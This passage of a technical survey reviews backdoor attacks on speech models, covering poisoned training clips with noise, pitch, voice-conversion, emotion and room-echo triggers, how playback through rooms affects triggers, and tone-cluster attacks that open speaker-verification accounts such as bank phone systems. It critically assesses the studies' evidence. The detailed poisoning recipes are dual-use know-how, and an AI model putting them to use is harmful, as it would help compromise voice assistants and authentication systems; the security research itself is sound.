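These results apply to people inspecting training clips. In the room the trigger was much louder. Six people spoke each command ten times while a phone a metre from the microphone played the noise at 55 dB, about the volume of normal conversation and 17 dB above the background in the lab. The attack succeeded more than 79% of the time for every speaker. Changing the volume of the trigger gave these average rates:

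| Trigger volume | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 45 dB | 57.96% |
| 50 dB | 79.63% |
| 55 dB | 81.48% |
| 60 dB | 92.96% |
| 65 dB | 94.07% |

Lan and colleagues acknowledge that people would easily notice a trigger that is too loud. Their listening test didn't include the noise at any of these volumes, so it doesn't show which of them would go unnoticed in a room.

### Whole sentences

All of these attacks target classifiers. An attack on a transcription model has to tie the trigger to a phrase instead of a single label. Lan and colleagues considered this too demanding for *FlowMur* and left it for later work.

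CuckooAttack and TrojanModel target speech-to-text models. *GhostWord* (2026), which proposes a rival attack, reproduced both and found high success rates when the data was not cleaned. Such attacks leave traces, usually a recurring phrase in the transcripts or non-speech sounds added to the recordings. Preprocessing the transcripts cut both attacks' success rates to nearly zero. For CuckooAttack on MMS, a multilingual speech model from Meta, the rate in Lithuanian was 0.0%.

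Voice activity detection, which finds the stretches of audio that contain speech and discards the rest, can remove trigger sounds attached to a recording. Krčo and colleagues describe a 2024 attack that tied environmental sounds to transcripts of different lengths while fine-tuning Whisper. Voice activity detection weakened this attack, but it is probably less effective against a sound that plays while someone is talking, because it keeps that stretch of audio.

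### Birdsong that isn't the attacker's

A naturally occurring sound can also trigger the backdoor when the attacker doesn't want it to. Xin and colleagues count this as an advantage because nobody has to be there to play the sound, and other researchers deliberately choose a noise that is common around the victim. But a voice assistant that detects the command "off" whenever it rains will soon look faulty. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that rain and whistling set off the backdoor more often than thunder would, and are easier to detect for the same reason.

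How often a backdoor fires by accident depends on what the network has learned. It may respond to birdsong in general, or only to the bird recording in the poisoned clips, in which case other birds won't trigger it and the attacker has to play that recording. The tests with rain, whistles and bird calls don't show which is true, because they apparently used the same recordings in training and testing. The best evidence that a network can learn the general sound comes from Xin and colleagues, who recorded people speaking while cicadas sang and used the recordings as poisoned data. The attack's success rate stayed high in real surroundings.

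An ordinary false activation rate could miss the problem. Suppose a bird is audible in 1 of every 200 clean test clips and always sets off the backdoor. The measured rate would be 0.5%, which is easy to mistake for normal errors, while someone who works beside an open window in spring might trigger the backdoor every morning. A better test would run the model on many recordings of other birds, but Xin and colleagues report no such test.

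## Triggers made by altering the speech itself

With a transformation trigger, a listener hears an ordinary voice that is higher, slower, angrier or someone else's. In *Going In Style*, Koffas, Pajola and colleagues (2022) write the altered recording as S(x), where x is the original and S is an operation such as a pitch shift. Because the change depends on x, it differs between recordings, whereas an additive trigger is often the same sound every time. S can also add the echo of a particular room.

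To use a transformation trigger, such as a change in pitch, an attacker has to supply the whole utterance, either by speaking it or by submitting an altered recording. An attacker with a loudspeaker can play a beep while a victim is speaking, but can't change the pitch of the victim's words.

### Pitch and a masked tone

Cai and colleagues, whose ten listeners rejected every clip with a learned noise trigger, built two attacks of their own. The first is PBSM, short for pitch boosting and sound masking. It raises the pitch of a recording and then hides a short high tone in it. Raising the pitch by n semitones multiplies every frequency by

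$$p=2^{n/12}$$

The program raises the pitch by five semitones, a factor of 2^(5/12), or about 1.33, which moves a voice from 120 Hz to 160 Hz. (*Going In Style* prints the formula with e in place of 2, evidently by mistake.) It then inserts the tone at the loudest 100 milliseconds, usually part of a vowel.

The loud vowel is meant to hide the tone through auditory masking, in which one sound makes another harder or impossible to hear. Each frequency most strongly moves a different part of a membrane in the inner ear, and the parts for neighbouring frequencies overlap. A loud sound already moves its part of the membrane, so a weaker sound of similar frequency adds too little movement to notice. Low sounds hide higher ones better than the reverse, and masking continues for a fraction of a second after the loud sound ends. But a tone far above the frequencies in the vowel would still be audible.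 Raising the pitch of the speech helps because it brings the speech closer in frequency to the tone.

When 1% of the clips in a ten-word subset of Speech Commands were poisoned, raising the pitch alone triggered the backdoor in 73% to 86% of tests across four networks. Adding the tone increased the success rate to 90–96%. Raising the pitch by one semitone, which few listeners would notice in a stranger's voice, worked at most 38% of the time.

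### Someone else's voice

Cai and colleagues' second attack, VSVC (voiceprint selection and voice conversion), changes a voice's timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices at the same pitch and loudness. A voice conversion model repeats the words of a recording in a chosen person's voice. Cai and colleagues converted 1% of the clips to the voice of one speaker from VCTK, a public collection of English recordings, and labelled them all "left". The attack succeeded 92.3% to 99.6% of the time. Results were similar with five different voices.

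When Cai and colleagues poisoned 9% of the samples, altering only recordings of the target word, the average success rate was 81% for PBSM and 73% for VSVC.

### Guitar effects

For JingleBack, the attack in *Going In Style*, Koffas, Pajola and colleagues applied digital guitar effects to spoken commands, using a free software library from Spotify. They also asked 30 people to identify the words in 250 clips, with three people judging each clip.

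| Effect | Words that listeners recognised |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| Pitch raised by ten semitones | 71% |
| Distortion | 80% |
| Chorus, which mixes in a delayed copy | 89% |
| Pitch shift, distortion and chorus | 45% |
| Chorus, distortion and reverberation | 86% |
| Extra volume, a high-pass filter and a phaser (a sweeping filter) | 86% |

The attack succeeded up to 96% of the time with at most 1% of the data poisoned. Only two of the six styles worked when the poisoned clips kept their correct labels. One used the phaser, and the other combined pitch shift, distortion and chorus, which made most words unrecognisable. Models without a backdoor misclassified about 70% of clips altered with that combination or with the pitch shift alone, so an attacker who would accept any wrong answer may not need a backdoor.

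The phaser style also worked on models that identify speakers. It succeeded 77.4% of the time with 24 speakers and 99.5% with five.

Later papers describe JingleBack inconsistently. Wang and colleagues call it a "music jingle convolution" and report a 97% success rate for their version, but that figure may be for a different trigger.

### Rhythm, padding and phase

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks*, changed only the speed of speech. Their method, RSRT (random spectrogram rhythm transformation), works on the mel spectrogram. To stretch a word, it copies some time frames and puts each copy next to its original. Copying every frame doubles the word's length. To halve the length, it merges each pair of neighbouring frames into one, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. A neural vocoder, a network that turns spectrograms into sound, then produces the new recording.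 Finally, the method adds silence at both ends to restore the original duration.

On the second version of Speech Commands, doubling or halving the length of the speech gave attack success rates above 99% with 250 to 300 poisoned clips. In a separate test of a smaller change, stretching the speech by a fifth, the attack succeeded 10.67% of the time with 50 poisoned clips and 86.75% with 200.

The added silence makes it harder to tell what the networks learned. Real recordings have faint background noise before and after a word, while the poisoned clips have pure silence there, so the networks could have learned the silence as part of the trigger. Squeezing a word leaves room for more silence, and it generally worked better than stretching. But silence can't be the whole explanation, because doubling a word worked far better than stretching it by a fifth, even though doubling leaves less silence.

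Padding, which adds extra samples to a recording, typically at the beginning or end, can also be the trigger. Wang and colleagues list PaddingBack, which uses this method, and PhaseBack, which injects a trigger into the phase, as attempts to make the change harder to perceive. If the added samples are all zero, a listener hears nothing unusual, but a simple program can find the run of exact zeros, and trimming the silence removes the trigger.

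Phase describes where each frequency component is in its cycle at a given moment, while magnitude describes how strong it is. People barely notice many phase changes, so a recording can sound the same after one. Ordinary spectrograms and MFCCs keep only the magnitudes, so a phase trigger is best suited to a network that takes the raw waveform. A network that takes a spectrogram receives only any side effects on the magnitudes.

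*Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning* (2026) cites two more transformation attacks from 2025. LRBA rearranges a speech synthesiser's internal representation, and CBA uses audio compression.

### Mood

Emotional prosody is the variation in pitch, loudness, speed and pauses that conveys a speaker's mood. In *EmoBack*, Schoof, Conti and colleagues (2024) used it as a trigger against models that identify speakers, relabelling recordings of speech in different emotions without altering the sound. They trained the models on an English and a Chinese set with ten speakers each and on a third set with 24 actors. If sadness was the trigger, they removed sad clips until the remaining ones made up 5% or 10% of the data, then labelled those with the target speaker's name. The highest success rate was 98.9%, with neutral speech as the trigger.

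This procedure leaves no correctly labelled sad speech in the training data, so the model tends to identify anyone who sounds sad as the target speaker. If the trigger were neutral speech, the model would misidentify most people most of the time, and its owner would notice almost immediately. The reported clean accuracy of at least 86.4% doesn't reflect these errors, because the clean test set excludes clips with the trigger emotion. The attacker also needs more access to the data to remove correct clips than to alter a few.

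In *EmoAttack*, Yao, Xing and colleagues (2024) used software that changes the emotion in a recording but keeps the words and the voice. They chose clips that an emotion recogniser had classed as neutral, converted them to another emotion and changed their labels. On Speech Commands, 50 to 60 poisoned clips gave attack success rates of at least 99.95%.

The two studies differ on which emotions work best. Anger and happiness worked fastest in *EmoAttack*, while happiness and surprise tended to do worst on *EmoBack*'s two larger datasets. The difference in method may explain this. Converting neutral speech to an intense emotion changes it a lot, which gives the network more to learn from. In natural speech, happiness and surprise can sound alike, as Schoof and colleagues suggest, so a network may confuse them.

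It is also unclear whether the *EmoAttack* networks learned emotion at all. An emotion recogniser run on the converted clips had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of only about 0.74, yet the backdoor fired on nearly every clip. The recogniser makes mistakes, but the gap suggests that the networks had learned some other trace of the conversion software.

### Several triggers in one model

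*SPBA* (Yao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses a speech language model, which reads a text aloud in the manner of a reference recording. The attacker transcribes a clip and gives the model the transcript and, for example, a recording of an angry speaker. The model generates the same words in an angry voice. Each new reference recording can provide a new trigger, and the researchers planted up to five in one network: a female voice, a male voice, anger, sadness and happiness.

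An attacker who plants several triggers must divide a limited number of poisoned clips among them, because altering too many clips would attract notice or reduce clean accuracy. If five triggers share 450 poisoned clips, the network gets 90 examples of each. With ordinary training on Speech Commands, five triggers needed 1,000 to 1,250 poisoned clips and still succeeded only 96.35% to 98.35% of the time.

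Triggers can also interfere with one another if they are too similar. Cai and colleagues planted three voice triggers in one model, each with its own target label. With voices chosen at random, the attacks succeeded 88% to 92% of the time. Choosing voices with widely separated speaker embeddings raised this to between 93% and 98%.

*SPBA* handles the competition by changing the training procedure. It treats the clean task and each trigger as separate losses. For each loss i, it computes the gradient g_i, which shows how changes to the network's weights affect that loss. It then chooses a coefficient λ_i for each loss by solving

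$$\min_{\lambda}\ \Big\|\sum_i \lambda_i g_i\Big\|^2\quad\text{with }\sum_i\lambda_i=1\text{ and }\lambda_i\ge 0$$

(The paper prints the last condition as λ_i ≥ 1, which is impossible when several coefficients add to 1.) Suppose two losses have perpendicular gradients of lengths 1 and 3. If the gradients were just added, a small training step would reduce the second loss nine times as much as the first. The formula gives coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1, so both losses fall at the same rate. This prevents one trigger from dominating the training.

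With this balancing, five triggers needed only 400 to 500 poisoned clips in total and succeeded at least 99.56% of the time. But the attacker has to control the training, so comparing this attack with ones that only alter data is unfair. An attacker who controls the training also has less reason to limit the number of poisoned clips, because the customer may never see the training data.

### Are these triggers stealthier?

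The table gives the main results. Some papers report clean accuracy only as a loss compared with a clean model.

| Attack | Data and models | Poisoned clips | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Listening test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBSM | Speech Commands, 10 words; four networks | 1% | 90.1–95.8% | 91.3–94.9%; loss of at most 0.4 points | 98% of clips sounded natural to 10 people |
| VSVC | Same | 1% | 92.3–99.6% | 91.0–94.9%; loss of at most 0.4 points | 100% sounded natural to the same 10 people |
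| JingleBack | Speech Commands, 30 words; three networks | Up to 1% | Up to 96% | F1 score fell by 0.24 points on average | 30 people recognised 45–89% of words |
| RSRT | Speech Commands, second version; four networks | 250–300 | 99.05–99.97% | Loss of 1.0–1.5 points | None |
| EmoBack | Three sets of emotional speech; three networks | 5% or 10% | Up to 98.9% | At least 86.4% | None; real recordings |
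| EmoAttack | Speech Commands, second version; four networks | 50–60 | 99.95–99.99% | Loss of 0.6–0.7 points | 3.98 out of 5 from 10 people; clean clips 4.12 |
| SPBA, five triggers | Same | 400–500 | 99.56–99.95% | Loss of 0.5–0.8 points | 3.98 out of 5 from 10 people; clean clips 4.12 |

Voice conversion has the best evidence that listeners won't notice the trigger. In Cai and colleagues' test, all ten listeners accepted every VSVC clip they heard, though each heard only five. They also accepted every clip with an ultrasonic trigger, so a trigger can go unnoticed without altering the speech. Unlike ultrasound, voice conversion has the advantage that a low-pass filter can't remove it.

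The evidence for pitch boosting is much weaker. Cai and colleagues' listeners accepted 98% of the PBSM clips, but the ten listeners in *EmoAttack* gave PBSM an average of 3.72 out of 5, barely above the 3.67 for a visible-patch attack borrowed from images. Xiong and colleagues' automatic quality score for a pitch shift with a masked sound was very low. Differences in implementation may explain some of this disagreement.

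The title of the rhythm attack paper includes the word "imperceptible", but Yao, Yang and colleagues relied on computed scores and had nobody listen to the clips. They also compared each altered clip with its original to show that speaker recognition software would still match the voices. Someone checking a dataset normally has no original to compare against. They might accept a slow recording as natural, but they could well notice a word stretched to twice its normal length.

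Some of the figures need particular caution. *SPBA* and *EmoAttack* report identical average listening scores for clean speech, for three earlier attacks and for their own triggers, even though the two papers used different software to make their triggers. In *Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks*, the results for an ultrasonic trigger on three emotion recognition models are identical to the *EmoAttack* results on three command-word models. New experiments on different tasks are very unlikely to produce the same numbers. The claim that one trigger needs fewer clips than another therefore needs independent confirmation.

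A clip that sounds natural by itself can still stand out in a dataset. According to Yao and colleagues, the first version of Speech Commands has 64,727 clips from 1,881 speakers, or about 34 per speaker. At a 1% poisoning rate, VSVC adds about 237 clips in one voice, all with the same label. Someone who grouped the clips by voice would probably find the poisoned ones.

### Using the backdoor

Natural speech sets off *EmoBack* by design. The evidence that it can also set off PBSM is indirect. When Cai and colleagues raised the pitch of test clips without adding the tone, the backdoor still fired on 65% of ten-word clips and 71% of thirty-word clips. However, their pitch shift also moves the resonances of the vocal tract, which stay roughly the same when a person speaks at a higher pitch. Clean accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point, so ordinary high voices can't set off the backdoor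 often, although a few people might account for most of the errors.

Nobody tested the other attacks with naturally slow or angry speech, or with live speech from the person whose voice VSVC imitates. Running clean clips through the conversion software or vocoder without changing the voice, mood or speed would be a simple control to help show what the networks learned. If the backdoor still fired, the network would have learned traces of the software.

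The answer matters to the attacker, because it determines what equipment they need when using the backdoor. With *EmoBack* they need only act sad, and they can do so live. PBSM and JingleBack require simple audio processing, which could run while the attacker speaks. VSVC, *EmoAttack* and *SPBA* require a trained conversion or speech model, unless a real voice or emotion turns out to work as well. (Using an unaltered voice as the trigger from the beginning avoids the problem.)

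Cai and colleagues ran the only playback test of these attacks. They played altered recordings through computer speakers at about the volume of conversation and recorded them with a smartphone half a metre away. VSVC worked 80% of the time on average, and PBSM 53%. They attribute PBSM's lower rate to the phone failing to pick up the high tone, which is probably part of the reason. But their test on one network suggests that PBSM should still work about 65% of the time without the tone, so playback probably weakened the effect of the raised pitch as well.

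Wang and colleagues reproduced three of the attacks on a model that identifies 251 speakers, poisoning 20% of the training data. PBSM succeeded 95.8% of the time, JingleBack 97% and *EmoBack* 100%. Their separate playback test included none of the three. Their version of *EmoBack*, which they describe as emotional voice conversion, differs from the original.

Playback could also help to show whether the network had learned a real change in speech or a trace left by the software. Loudspeakers and microphones preserve pitch and speed well, but room noise fills in pure silence, and echoes alter phase and blur fine detail. If the rhythm attack still worked through a loudspeaker, that would be good evidence that the network had learned the rhythm.

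## What a room, a loudspeaker and a microphone do to a trigger

A model receives a trigger written into a file exactly as the attacker made it, but if the attacker plays the trigger aloud, the loudspeaker, the room, the microphone and the device's software all change it before it reaches the model. These changes alone can cause an attack that works on nearly every file to fail.

### The received signal

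A sound reaches a microphone directly and by bouncing off the walls, floor, ceiling and furniture. The room impulse response is what the microphone would record if the source made one very short click, so it includes all these arrivals. *AcoustiVision Pro* (Goswami, 2026) divides it into the direct sound, separate early reflections (typically within the first 50 to 80 milliseconds) and late reverberation, in which the echoes merge and die away.

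Any other sound behaves like a rapid series of clicks of different strengths, each followed by the same pattern of echoes. Adding them all up is called convolution:

$$(h*x)[n]=\sum_k h[k]\,x[n-k]$$

Here x is the original sound, h is the impulse response, and each h[k] adds a copy of x delayed by k samples. Suppose a loudspeaker and a microphone are 1.5 metres apart and both 2 metres from a wall. The echo travels 4.27 metres, so it arrives about 8 milliseconds after the direct sound, or 129 samples later at 16 kHz. Even if the wall absorbed nothing, the echo would have only 35% of the direct sound's amplitude, because it has travelled farther.

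If a person speaks while a loudspeaker elsewhere in the room plays the trigger δ, the microphone receives

$$y = h_s * x + h_t * \delta + n$$

where h_s is the impulse response from the speaker's mouth to the microphone, h_t is the one from the loudspeaker, and n is background noise. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Devil in the Room*, use a simpler version, h ∗ T(x) + n, for a recording that already contains the trigger and comes from one loudspeaker. The file then fixes the balance between speech and trigger. With a live speaker, the balance depends on how loudly the person talks and where both sources are. This may be part of the reason why Zhang and colleagues' faint trigger worked less often on live speech than on mixed recordings.

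### What each stage changes

Echoes stretch a short trigger. A room's reverberation time is how long a sound takes to decay by 60 dB, to a millionth of its energy. Chen and colleagues used five rooms for their main tests. The smallest had a reverberation time of 0.56 seconds, so a sound fell by 20 dB in about 0.19 seconds. If the tail is counted until it has fallen by that much, a 20-millisecond beep would leave one roughly nine times as long as the beep. In the largest room, with a reverberation time of 1.97 seconds, the tail would fill about two thirds of a one-second clip. A network that learned to respond to a short, clear beep may not respond once echoes have stretched it.

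Echoes can also weaken a pure tone. At 1 kHz, two copies whose paths differ by 17 centimetres arrive half a cycle apart and partly cancel, so moving the phone slightly can change the tone's strength a lot. Noise spread over many frequencies is less vulnerable, because echoes cancel only some of them at any one position.

Loudspeakers and microphones weaken frequencies outside their range. Small loudspeakers, for example, produce little deep bass. Chen and colleagues compared three microphones, two rated for 20 Hz to 20 kHz and one for 100 Hz to 16 kHz, so a 21 kHz trigger would be outside the rated range of all three.

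Loudness matters because speech and background noise can mask the trigger. A trigger 10 dB below the speech has 10^(−10/20), or about 0.32, of its amplitude and a tenth of its power. In open air, doubling the distance from a source halves the amplitude, a drop of 20 log₁₀ 2, or about 6 dB. Moving the loudspeaker from 1 metre to 2 metres from the microphone would therefore leave the trigger about 16 dB below the speech, with 0.16 of its amplitude.

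Indoors the loss is smaller, because echoes fill a room fairly evenly. Beyond a certain distance, called the critical distance, they carry more energy than the direct sound. A standard estimate for a source that radiates equally in all directions is

$$d_c \approx 0.057\sqrt{V/RT_{60}}$$

with the volume V in cubic metres, the reverberation time RT₆₀ in seconds and the result in metres. One of Chen and colleagues' rooms measured 6.80 by 5.85 by 2.70 metres and had a reverberation time of 1.29 seconds, which gives a critical distance of about 0.5 metres. In that room, moving a loudspeaker from 1 metre to 2 would reduce the total energy at the microphone by less than 1 dB. The direct sound would still lose 6 dB, so the trigger would arrive almost as loud but more blurred.

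The received-signal equation leaves out how the device then processes the signal. Automatic gain control turns quiet passages up and loud ones down. It scales speech and trigger together, so it can't make a trigger stand out from a vowel that masks it, but it can amplify a trigger that falls in a pause. Many audio models also normalise each recording's volume, as Wang and colleagues point out. Compression can do more damage because many audio codecs discard detail that people would barely hear, and some triggers consist of such detail. A traditional phone line carries only about 300 to 3,400 Hz, but a trigger can survive it, as *MasterKey* (2023) demonstrated with an attack on speaker verification.

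### Using the room as the trigger

Chen and colleagues' attack, TrojanRoom, uses a room's echo as the trigger. The attacker speaks in a particular room, carrying no equipment, and the backdoored model responds to the echoes that the room adds to the voice.

Researchers tested whether a network could learn a room's reverberation as a trigger. They measured a meeting room's impulse response by playing a tone that swept from 20 Hz to 20 kHz, then convolved 10% of the training clips with it and changed those clips' labels. When they played test recordings in that room from 1.5 metres away, the attack succeeded at least about 98% of the time on both a command-word model and a speaker-recognition model.

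A real attacker could hardly play loud sweeps in someone else's living room. TrojanRoom therefore estimates the room's echoes from its dimensions, its surface materials, and the positions of the microphone and the attacker. The attacker looks up how much sound each material absorbs and calculates the reverberation time with Eyring's formula:

$$RT_{60}=\frac{24\,(\ln 10)\,V}{-c\,S\,\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

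where c is the speed of sound, S is the total surface area and α is the average share of energy that the surfaces absorb. The absorption values that Chen and colleagues publish, which are for 1 kHz, give about 0.8 seconds for the room above, while they report an estimate of 1.23. They may have used other frequencies as well, but readers can't reproduce the estimate from the published values.

The estimate, along with the nine dimensions and coordinates, goes into a generator, a network trained on about 58,000 impulse responses from two public collections. A second network learned to distinguish real responses from generated ones, which pushed the generator towards realistic output. Different random inputs give different plausible responses for the same room, and Chen and colleagues generated 100 for each room.

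They convolved these with clips from a single class that the model isn't meant to recognise, such as a word outside its vocabulary or an unregistered speaker, and gave the clips the target label. They also added echoes from real rooms to the other clips, which is a common way to make speech models more robust. This probably helped the networks learn the echoes of one room instead of echoes in general. An attacker who can only alter data has to hope that the victim adds such echoes during training.

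The main tests covered six models in five rooms, which ranged from 3.46 by 3.18 metres to 9.39 by 7.20 metres. In each room, Chen and colleagues played 200 or 700 spoken commands and 1,000 or 2,500 longer utterances, depending on the size of the task. The attack's average success rate was 92.9% to 98.5% for command recognition and 97.4% to 100% for speaker recognition, and accuracy on ordinary recordings fell by less than 3 percentage points. To work well, the attack needed a poisoning rate of at least 5% or 6%, far higher than many triggers in audio files need.

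They also played older triggers aloud. A 1 kHz tone and a 21 kHz tone became much less effective. A burst of background noise still worked well, though it reduced the accuracy of two models. Shi and colleagues had optimised their learned trigger with simulated playback distortions, and it succeeded between 35% and 98% of the time. Echoes from randomly chosen rooms worked poorly as a trigger, so the attacker needs to know something about the room.

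Thirty volunteers then listened for altered recordings. They picked out 21.67% of those with room echoes and 49.54% to 86.66% of those with the older triggers. The 49.54% was for ultrasound, which people shouldn't be able to hear. Audible clicks or guessing could explain that result. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the volunteers flagged clean recordings, so it is possible that nobody noticed the room echoes.

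### How much the room can change

At 41 positions in the 6.80-by-5.85-metre room, the success rate ranged from 63.4% to 97.8% for command recognition and from 86.1% to 99.9% for speaker recognition. The rate was lowest close to the microphone, where direct sound outweighs the echoes. It stayed high more than 5 metres away, whereas most attacks that play a trigger aloud would be expected to weaken with distance. With each of the three microphones, the median success rate was above 80% for command recognition and above 98% for speaker recognition.

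The attack succeeded slightly less often when people walked around or when chairs were added or removed, and much less often when the desks and chairs were rearranged. In a separate simulation, Chen and colleagues measured the impulse responses of ten rooms, five of which resembled the original five in size and materials. A command-word backdoor made for one room worked 89.0% to 97.5% of the time in that room, 36.7% to 68.8% in the similar one and 2.2% to 42.5% in the others.

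Five volunteers also spoke to the models from 1.5 metres, each saying 200 commands and 50 longer utterances. The attacks' average success rates ranged from 43.39% to 95.05% on the command models and from 85.71% to 100% on the speaker models. The weaker command results suggest that the attack on those models works less well in practice than it did in tests with recordings played from a loudspeaker.

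Chen and colleagues say that the backdoor responds only to the attacker's voice or command, but the speaker models had apparently learned to accept unfamiliar voices in that room generally, since none of these volunteers was in the training data. A guest might then set off the backdoor by accident, and the owner could notice.

The reported accuracy on ordinary speech doesn't rule this out, because in the playback tests the ordinary recordings came from 0.2 metres, where there is little echo, and the triggered ones from 1.5 metres. A false activation rate for other people speaking from 1.5 metres would be more informative.

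A person's live voice should also pass liveness detection, which is designed to catch replayed recordings. Two detectors failed to separate triggered speech from ordinary speech, with error rates of about 40%. But both kinds of speech were live, so a detector of replayed sound would not be expected to tell them apart.

### Training on simulated rooms

Attackers who play a separate trigger can make it more robust by including echoes when they design it. The method extends the random positions used for learned triggers. Let δ_τ be the trigger starting at time τ. The attacker looks for

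$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau,h_s,h_t,n}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(h_s*x+h_t*\delta_\tau+n),\,y_t\big)\Big]$$

At each step, the program now also picks a room, positions in it for the loudspeaker and microphone, and some noise, then adjusts the trigger according to what the microphone would receive. Because these adjustments average over many rooms, the trigger comes to depend on features that survive in most of them rather than in only one.

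An attacker who can't optimise the trigger can still add a different room's echoes to it in each poisoned clip, so that the network learns many versions of the same sound. Simulated echoes made Zhang and colleagues' faint trigger work much better on live speech. But they probably also make the backdoor less precise, because a network that accepts many versions of a trigger may also accept ordinary sounds that resemble it.

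The simulated rooms are usually empty boxes. A program can treat each wall as a mirror and calculate when sound would arrive from the source's reflection behind it. Goswami's public collection uses this method for early echoes and traces random sound paths for the late ones. Its reverberation times range from 0.08 to 1.43 seconds and average 0.42 seconds. Two of Chen and colleagues' five rooms had longer reverberation times than any in the collection, so training a trigger only on this collection would not cover them. Simulated echoes also leave out loudspeaker distortion and automatic gain, which the attacker has to model separately.

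An attacker who can alter the model can also adapt it to the trigger. *TrojanModel* (2023) attacks speech-to-text systems this way, using an unsuspicious sound such as background music as the trigger. Wang and colleagues describe it as jointly optimising the trigger and the acoustic model, the part of the recogniser that processes the sound. In general, joint optimisation means minimising the loss above plus the ordinary loss on clean speech, over both the trigger and the network's weights θ. The trigger and the weights can then make up for each other's weaknesses. But according to its abstract, *TrojanModel* doesn't retrain the target model. The two descriptions would be consistent if the attacker optimises only an added or altered part and leaves the original weights unchanged.

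The attack also worked when a physical loudspeaker played the audio to a microphone, but Wang and colleagues note that low-pass filtering and resampling can neutralise its trigger. Playing audio through a loudspeaker also filters it, so a worse loudspeaker or a more reverberant room may be enough to disable the trigger.

### Published playback tests

| Trigger and study | Equipment and distance | Speech during the test | Size of the test | Attack success rate |
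|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 kHz tone, Koffas and colleagues | Laptop or home-cinema speakers; up to 1.5 m | None, or live words | One phone, four distances | Over 80% up to 1 m in silence with the cinema speakers; failed over speech |
| Faint trigger, Zhang and colleagues | Loudspeaker; 1–2 m for mixed recordings | Mixed into the file, or live | Three live speakers in one office | 80.5–90.5% mixed; 65.5–72% live, by data poisoning alone |
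| Learned noise, Lan and colleagues | Phone playing the trigger 1 m from the microphone | Live | Six people, each command ten times | 58–94%, rising with trigger volume |
| Altered voice or pitch, Cai and colleagues | Computer speakers; 0.5 m | The altered recording itself | One phone, one distance | 80% for voice; 53% for pitch with a tone |
| Room echoes, Chen and colleagues | Loudspeaker; 1.5 m | Recorded | Five rooms, 200–2,500 recordings per task in each | 93–99% on commands; 97–100% on speakers |
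| Room echoes, Chen and colleagues | No loudspeaker; 1.5 m | Live | Five people, 250 utterances each | 43–95% on commands; 86–100% on speakers |
| Tone, everyday sound and room echoes, Wang and colleagues | Loudspeaker and three phones in a meeting room | Recorded, with the trigger in the file | Ten clips per attack and task, 180 recordings | 90–100% |

Most of these tests are too small to give precise success rates. A trigger that works 74% of the time will succeed on all ten clips in about one ten-clip test in twenty. Recording the same ten clips on three phones gives thirty results that aren't independent. Even Chen and colleagues' thousands of recordings come from only five rooms, and their main tests used a single distance. The live tests each involved three to six people, too few to show how much success varies between voices.

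## Backdoors that pass speaker verification

A bank's phone system can use speaker verification to check a caller's identity by comparing the caller's voice with earlier recordings of the customer they claim to be. Speaker verification systems are harder to backdoor than classifiers because most customers enrol after training, so their voices never appear in the data that the attacker poisons.

### From recording to decision

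A developer first trains a network on recordings of many people. The network turns each recording x into a speaker embedding f(x), and training moves the embeddings of one person closer together and those of different people farther apart. To enrol a customer, the bank records n sentences and stores the average of their embeddings, the voiceprint:

$$v=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)$$

When someone later claims to be that customer, the system computes the cosine similarity between the new embedding and the voiceprint:

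$$s=\frac{f(x)\cdot v}{\|f(x)\|\,\|v\|}$$

The result is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The system accepts the caller if s is above a threshold T.

Raising T makes the system reject more impostors but also more real customers. Researchers summarise this trade-off with the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the rate of accepting impostors equals the rate of rejecting real customers. Studies of verification use it in place of clean accuracy, and a lower value is better.

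In speaker identification, unlike verification, the model picks a name from a fixed list. Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* that the closed-set version assigns a listed name even to a stranger. The people on the list are also the labels in the training data, so an attacker can relabel clips containing the trigger with the victim's name. The emotional-speech attack of Schoof and colleagues and the attack of Xiong and colleagues both work this way. In verification, a future customer has no label in the training data for an attacker to target. This difference matters because, according to Wang and colleagues, security systems mostly use verification.

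An attacker who has a few seconds of the victim's speech can clone the voice instead, which Kamel and colleagues consider much more feasible than poisoning. A backdoor is more useful to an attacker who has no recording of the victim or wants to get into many accounts.

### Why one trigger reaches so few customers

An attacker who doesn't know who the future customers will be might add the same trigger to recordings of every training speaker, hoping the network will learn to match it to anyone. A small example with two-dimensional embeddings shows the difficulty. Three customers have voiceprints at 0°, 90° and 200°, and the system accepts similarities above 0.75, which correspond to angles below about 41°.

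| Direction of the trigger's embedding | Customer at 0° | Customer at 90° | Customer at 200° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | **0.98** | 0.17 | −0.98 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | −0.91 |
| 80° | 0.17 | **0.98** | −0.50 |
| 190° | −0.98 | −0.17 | **0.98** |

The trigger at 45° lies halfway between two customers and opens neither account. The other three triggers each open one account, so an attacker who tries all three gets into every account. Each trigger covers about 83° of the circle, so covering every possible customer would take at least five triggers.

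Zhai, Li and colleagues (2020) tested the single-trigger approach on two networks, d-vector and x-vector, in *Backdoor Attack Against Speaker Verification*. They used TIMIT, in which 630 people read ten sentences each, and 500 speakers from VoxCeleb, a collection of speech from YouTube videos. In three of the four combinations of network and dataset, the trigger passed at most 2.5% of the time. With d-vector on VoxCeleb it passed 99.5% of the time, but the equal error rate rose from 12.0% to 21.1%. The network had apparently learned to place all speakers close together, which also put the trigger close to all of them.

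### A tone for each group of voices

Zhai and colleagues therefore used several triggers. They ran an existing embedding network on the training recordings, averaged the embeddings for each speaker, and grouped the speakers into 20 clusters of similar voices. They then inserted a quiet tone into 15% of each cluster's data, using a different frequency for each cluster. A new customer's voice will probably resemble those in one of the clusters, so the system may accept that cluster's tone as the customer's voice.

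The attacker doesn't know which cluster that is, so they play all 20 tones in turn. Zhai and colleagues counted the attack as a success if any tone passed. With d-vector, it succeeded for 63.5% of enrolments on TIMIT and 52.0% on VoxCeleb. With x-vector, it succeeded for 47.3% and 45.0%. The equal error rate rose by about one percentage point in three cases and by 4.4 points in the fourth.

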